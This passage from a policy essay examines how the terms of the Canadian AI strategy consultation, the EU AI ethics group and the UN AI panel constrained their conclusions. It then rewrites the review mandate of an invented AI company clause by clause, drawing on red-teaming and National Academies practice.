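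Some critics of the consultation agree with part of that decision. Geist thought the government was justified in dropping an AI act like Europe's, which few countries have copied. He found it harder to understand why the strategy had no clear transparency requirements, such as a duty for companies to disclose which works they used to train their models. In The Walrus' *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026), the political scientist Blair Attard-Frost objects that the planned safeguards are largely voluntary.

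The public's concerns had some effect on the strategy's order and language. Trust and safety came last among the four launch themes, but protecting Canadians is the first of the strategy's six pillars, and the government calls trust its "north star". But the only sum under the first pillar is $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a tenth of what the government will put into its fund for growing companies.

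The government also used public distrust to justify its own plan. The strategy cites surveys in which 36% of Canadians consider AI harmful to society, 34% consider it good, and half regard it as a threat to humanity. It describes low trust and low literacy as the "binding constraints" on adoption, and offers free training. Danica Pawlick-Potts, a researcher quoted by The Walrus, complained that the government had treated dissent as something to cure rather than understand. Cynthia Khoo, a human rights lawyer, said that the government had gone straight to "How?" without asking "Should we?". The survey eight months earlier had also left out the second question.

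The groups behind the boycott ran their own People's Consultation, open until March 2026. Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026) reports that they delivered the results to the prime minister and two other ministers on 30 March. Participants worried about losing jobs and income, and some suggested taxing companies that profit from AI. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association wanted compulsory equity and human rights assessments of AI in the public sector. One parents' group objected to the idea that AI is inevitable, an assumption built into the official survey.

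The rival consultation received 65 submissions, compared with more than 11,300 for the government's, so it is even weaker evidence of what most Canadians think. It probably also came too late to affect the strategy. According to Baker McKenzie's *Canada federal government releases refreshed national AI strategy* (2026), the government had outlined all six pillars by April, and that month Solomon described the strategy as "ready to go". The strategy does not include the compulsory assessments, and Khoo noted that the term "human rights" does not appear in it. The groups' boycott in October kept their names off a process they distrusted, but it may have hurt their case by also keeping their arguments out of the public data.

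If the right answer had been that Canada should slow down until it had binding rules, individual respondents could have said so, and a task force member could have written it. But no question covered it, few members were likely to argue for it, and nobody was assigned to weigh it against the minister's plan. People could therefore offer that conclusion as an opinion, but the process could not reach it as a finding. Scassa's description of the strategy as "largely predetermined" is right about its direction, including the absence of an AI law, but less accurate about its contents. For example, the chapter on alliances resembles the LawZero proposal for a coalition of middle powers, though Canada and Germany had also begun such an alliance in February.

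In July 2026 the Government of Canada (2026) reopened at least one question when it began a separate consultation on AI transparency, the gap Geist had found hardest to understand.

### Europe's red lines

In Europe, the calls for red lines disappeared while the experts were still writing, earlier than in Canada, where the experts' own reports kept them but the summary did not. In June 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, having selected its 52 members after an open call. The Commission also gave the group its two tasks, to write ethics guidelines and then to make recommendations on policy and investment. The chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was a former president of Nokia.

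One member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, described the work in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019, when the guidelines came out. He counted four ethicists among the 52 members and wrote that industry was heavily represented. He and a machine-learning expert from the online retailer Zalando had the job of drafting red lines, things nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control.

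Ala-Pietilä then asked Metzinger whether they could remove the word "non-negotiable". After that, Metzinger wrote, many industry representatives and other members who wanted a "positive vision" insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" as well. The published guidelines have a section on "critical concerns" instead. He called the result ethics washing, meaning that industry uses ethical debate to delay real regulation.

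This is one participant's account, and he was on the losing side, but it fits the draft the group published in December 2018, in which members admitted they had not yet agreed on how serious these concerns were. The Commission's terms did not rule out red lines, but 52 people had to put their names to one text, which gave every large bloc of members a chance to weaken it. Membership therefore mattered more than in Canada, where Wells could ask for red lines without anyone's consent.

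Metzinger himself offered one good reply to his criticism. He thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject, even though they were a compromise he was not proud of. One can also argue that a ban belongs in law rather than in voluntary guidelines. Within months, the group's second document, in June 2019, restored at least one of the red lines by calling for a prohibition on mass scoring of individuals. The EU's AI Act of 2024 then made several kinds of social scoring illegal. The red line on weapons did not become law, because the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

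### The UN's scientific panel

Military AI is also outside the remit of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, set the panel's terms in a resolution of August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year the panel must summarise the research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

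The Assembly split the power to choose members between itself and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. He picked 40 names from more than 2,600 applicants to an open call, and the Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which has the most powerful AI companies, voted against the list but could not veto it. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. This process guards against a one-sided panel better than Solomon's did, because no single official both wrote the questions and chose the members.

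Governments wrote the terms, and many of those governments are buying or building military AI. A government that wanted to keep its weapons programmes away from scientific scrutiny would have welcomed the exclusion. One that wanted a ban on autonomous weapons would probably not have chosen it, but might have accepted it in order to have a panel.

This exclusion is easier to justify than the exclusion of policymakers from the inquiry into Iraq's weapons, because another UN forum in Geneva has discussed autonomous weapons for years. But diplomats run that forum, and because its subject is weapons, it has no duty to assess AI that sorts intelligence or recommends targets to a human officer. Military and civilian AI are also hard to separate, since an army can use the same language model as a hospital. The panel could report that such models make serious mistakes under pressure, but its terms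 would keep it from examining the effects of those mistakes in war.

The word "non-prescriptive" also restricts the panel. The panel can report that a use of AI is dangerous, but it cannot recommend that governments forbid it. The UN's climate panel works under a similar rule, and governments can fairly argue that scientists should supply the evidence and let governments decide. But the AI panel could not draw up red lines like Metzinger's, even if all 40 members wanted them.

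## Writing terms that leave the answer open: a worked example

A few words in a resolution set the limits on the UN panel. A company can limit a review just as tightly with a mandate that looks routine, as the example of an invented AI company shows.

The company's staff test each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and a safety committee compares the results with fixed limits. The chief executive then decides whether to release the model, and may waive a test if time is short. The company commissions a red team to review this policy. Two things are wrong with it, though the board knows about neither. The tests are too weak to reveal some dangerous abilities, and the chief executive has twice waived one. The draft mandate has six clauses:

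1. **Question.** The team will confirm that the company followed its release policy for its latest model, and will suggest improvements.
2. **Scope.** The team will examine the tests that staff ran before the release. Management decisions, and models that only employees use, are outside its mandate.
3. **Members.** The head of model releases will appoint three people who know the company's systems.
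4. **Time.** The team will start on a date the company chooses and report within 15 working days.
5. **Access.** The company will provide the documents it considers relevant.
6. **Publication.** The company may comment on drafts and will publish a summary. It may end the review at any time, in confidence.

### Two models to borrow from

The US Navy's security programme for its ballistic missile submarines had run for about thirty years when the Defense Science Board described it in 2003. The Navy set it up to find weaknesses the Soviet Union might exploit. It later turned to checking intelligence findings, and then to terrorism and security in port. The Board attributes the programme's long life largely to principles that hardly changed. The programme had an accepted national purpose, steady funding, very able people, access to the details of the submarines and freedom to criticise. It worked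 closely with the intelligence agencies without being subordinate to them. It answered directly to a senior official who could order changes but did not manage the submarines.

The programme also had a second customer, the Navy's own submarine hunters, with a reason to welcome bad news. They were interested in the weaknesses it found, presumably because Soviet submarines might share them.

The Navy's programme relied on physics, so calculation could settle disputes that would remain matters of judgement in a review of a release policy. The programme also doesn't show how to handle publication, because its customers were inside the government. The US National Academies are a better model for that. Federal agencies pay for most of their studies, according to the National Academies' *Our Study Process* (about 2016), so the Academies have long had to protect their committees from sponsors.

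### Question and scope

Under the draft question, the team cannot conclude that the policy is too weak. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company followed its policy, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the policy is good enough. A company that runs every test its policy requires has complied with it, even if the tests reveal little.

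By writing "confirm", the company also tells the team which answer it expects. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, uses the same word. It describes outside assessments as a way to "confirm evaluations or claims" about safety, though it adds that they can bring independent methods and extra expertise.

The National Academies work out each study's questions with the sponsor, but a committee of their governing board must approve the scope before the sponsor receives a formal proposal. The committee often changes the wording and occasionally turns down a study it considers badly framed. The National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work* also forbids work that appears to have "a foregone conclusion".

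A question can be too open as well. If the company asked for a review of "our approach to safety", the team might spend its first month deciding what to look at. The Defense Science Board wanted terms that are broad, but not so broad that the task becomes impossible. The rewritten clause therefore asks two definite questions and lists some possible answers:

> **Question.** Would this policy stop the company from releasing a dangerous model, and has the company followed it? The team may conclude that the policy is sound, too strict or too weak, or that the company should withdraw a model.

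The draft's scope protects the chief executive, because a waiver is a management decision. It also prevents the team from concluding that a model was already dangerous while only employees were using it. The Defense Science Board counts "it is outside our mandate" among the phrases that discourage people from challenging assumptions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to look at the whole company, including its internal use of AI, and to adjust the scope as problems emerge.

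The National Academies allow less freedom on this point. A substantive change to a study needs the agreement of every sponsor, and outside reviewers check that the report does not go beyond its task. That is reasonable when an independent board has already vetted the task. The invented company has no such board, so its team needs the power to widen the scope. Team B took vague terms as permission to attack much older estimates, so the team should have to justify any extension:

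> **Scope.** The team will examine any decision, no matter who made it, that affects whether the company releases a model or uses it internally. The team may examine other matters if it explains why in its report.

### Members

In the draft, the head of releases chooses the people who will judge the release policy, and they must already know the company's systems. Most such people work there, used to work there or hope to. These reviewers might well report a badly run test, but they are unlikely to conclude that their colleagues test for the wrong things, or that the head of releases should lose control of testing.

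The Navy's programme answered to someone outside the submarines' management, and the nearest equivalent in a company is the board's independent directors. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends a team that mixes experts with good analytical thinkers who do not know the subject. It considers six members ideal. A team of fewer than four begins to lack diversity, and in a team of more than eight each person contributes less. Homewood and colleagues similarly propose hiring both big accounting firms, which they rate high on checking compliance and low on knowledge of AI, and specialist AI evaluators, which they rate the other way round.

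The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires the National Academies to publish committee members' names and short biographies and let the public comment. Appointments are provisional at first. The comment period lasts 20 days and reopens whenever someone joins, according to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*. The National Academies accept members who have a point of view and try to balance those views, but a financial conflict of interest normally disqualifies a member.

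These procedures can fail. The watchdog group POGO (2021) described a 14-member committee of the National Academies on which two people had disclosed conflicts of interest and seven more had undisclosed ties, together a majority. Public comment is a weak protection if the public doesn't know about the ties. The rewritten clause therefore requires disclosure and adds the cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend for people moving between AI companies and auditing. Choosing members by lot would be safer still if there were enough qualified people.

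> **Members.** The independent directors will appoint six people, three of them AI specialists. None may have worked for the company in the past three years or may join it in the next two. The company will publish their names and financial ties, and the public will have 20 days to comment before work begins.

### Time and access

Homewood and colleagues warn that a company that picks the start date can wait until its records look good. This one could wait for a release in which nobody had waived a test. Fifteen working days would also make it very hard for the team to show that the tests miss dangerous abilities, because it would have to design and run better ones. In *A Simple Handbook for Non-Traditional Red Teaming*, written for Australia's defence department, Kardos and Dexter (2017) suggest a trial run to find out how long the work will take.

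A longer review creates a different problem, because the company may change its models or tests before the team reports. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse when an assumption no longer holds.

> **Time.** The team will start on 1 March and report by 31 August. This deadline will be extended by one day for each day the company is late with a file. The team may warn the board of an urgent danger at any time. Its report will state which changes at the company would make its findings out of date.

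The draft's access clause could hide both faults in the policy. Homewood and colleagues sort a reviewer's possible sources into four tiers, and at the invented company each tier would reveal something different:

| Tier | Examples | What the team could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes | The chief executive may waive tests |
| Procedural | Internal reports, approval emails | The chief executive did so twice |
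| Operational | Staff interviews, message threads | Engineers objected |
| Technical | Test results, the models themselves | The tests miss dangerous abilities |

The company could send several hundred pages from the first tier and truthfully call them relevant. But full access carries a security risk. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to reach data held by the bank Capital One. They suggest supervised reading rooms and a record of which files each reviewer opens. They also warn that employees may hold back for fear of retaliation or of breaking confidentiality agreements.

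> **Access.** The team may see any file, question any employee in private and run its own tests on the models. The company will release employees from confidentiality for this purpose. It may keep sensitive files in a reading room and record who opens them. If the company refuses a request, the team will report the refusal.

### Publication

Under the draft terms, the public might not learn of either fault even if the team found both. The company could press for softer wording when it comments on drafts of the report, leave the findings out of its summary, or end the review once it sees what the evidence is likely to show.

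The National Academies do not show drafts to sponsors. Their *Guidelines for the Review of Products* forbid anyone to disclose a committee's findings until outside experts have reviewed the report and every author has approved it. The reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the findings, not whether they agree with them. After the review and approvals, only minor editorial corrections can be made.

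An AI company has a better case for seeing part of a draft, because outsiders may misdescribe a complicated system or reveal a dangerous detail by accident. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. They would also let it publish a redacted version, provided its board gets the full report. The rewritten clause separates the facts from the conclusions:

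> **Publication.** The company will publish these terms before the review starts. It may check the factual sections for errors and secrets, but will not see the conclusions until they are final. The board will receive the full report, and the team will publish it within 30 days. The company may redact secrets if it marks each redaction, but it may not redact conclusions. If the review ends early, the team will publish the reason.

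### Checks before the report appears

A reader who has the terms and the members' names can judge the design while the team is still at work. They can start by listing the findings that would most embarrass the sponsor and checking whether any clause blocks them. In the draft, the wording of the question is enough to block the finding that the tests are too weak. The rewritten terms are much better, but they let the independent directors choose the members. The most embarrassing finding would now be that those directors ignored warnings about the tests. The scope allows the team to report this, but the directors could avoid appointing anyone likely to look for it. To prevent that, an outside body would have to choose the members.

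Another check is whether the sponsor's opponents would accept the members. The UK Ministry of Defence has a technique called stakeholder mapping, in which planners list everyone who could affect a plan or be affected by it, then rate each one's importance and how strongly they support or oppose the plan. Planners use it to win people over, but a reader can use it to decide whom to ask about the members. For the AI company, the list might include a safety campaigner, an engineer who resigned over the waivers, and a product manager who thinks the policy is already too slow. If the campaigner and the product manager could both accept the same six people, the team is probably not one-sided. Opponents should answer before they know the findings, or they may judge the members by the result.

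Finally, a reader can ask who would find out if the sponsor stopped the review early. Only the company and three people bound to secrecy would know under the draft, whereas under the rewritten terms the public would already know that a review had begun, and the team would have to explain why it had ended. Outsiders cannot make any of these checks if a company does not publish its terms.

### What independence costs

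Under the rewritten terms, the review takes six months, plus 20 days for public comment, instead of the three weeks in the draft. If the company releases a model every four months, it will release at least one more before the team reports. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that outside red teams take time to set up, use a lot of resources and can cause resentment. Partly for those reasons, the 2021 edition of its handbook concentrates on quick techniques that staff can apply to their own work.

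Outsiders may also know too little to be useful. The Defense Science Board found this in American missile defence, where red teams that had little contact with the system's designers tended to have little effect on the programme. The Board was unsure whether even the young engineers whose home-made countermeasures flew in tests had made much difference. Teams that constantly exchanged information with the designers could do more but were hard to sustain. The Board still wanted close contact between the two sides, so the AI company's team should often meet the staff who run the tests, even though friendly contact may make it less willing to criticise them.

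An organization that carries out its studies independently does not necessarily control what it studies. According to FABBS's *NASEM Calls for Simplified Federal Research Regulations and Policies* (2025), the National Academies depend heavily on federal money. They can refuse to study a badly framed question, but they cannot make an agency fund a study of a better one.

Even sound terms can fail if the members guess what the sponsor wants. The *Red Team Handbook*, from the US Army's University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, opens with an imagined planning meeting. The planners decide mostly by what they believe their leader wants, and the plan fails.

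The AI company's chief executive could have the same effect by remarking at the first meeting that the next launch is in June and everyone is counting on the team. The remark would not break the terms of reference, but a member who had meant to write "the tests are too weak" might now write "the company could strengthen its tests over time".

Some practices make a predetermined conclusion less likely. The UK Ministry of Defence suggests that everyone speak once before anyone speaks twice, and that the most senior people speak last. The National Academies let any member publish a dissent. Kardos and Dexter want sponsors to commit to accepting the findings, whatever they are. The Defense Science Board thought an organisation's culture might matter more than anything else, and that the organisations most in need of a red team often have a culture hostile to one.
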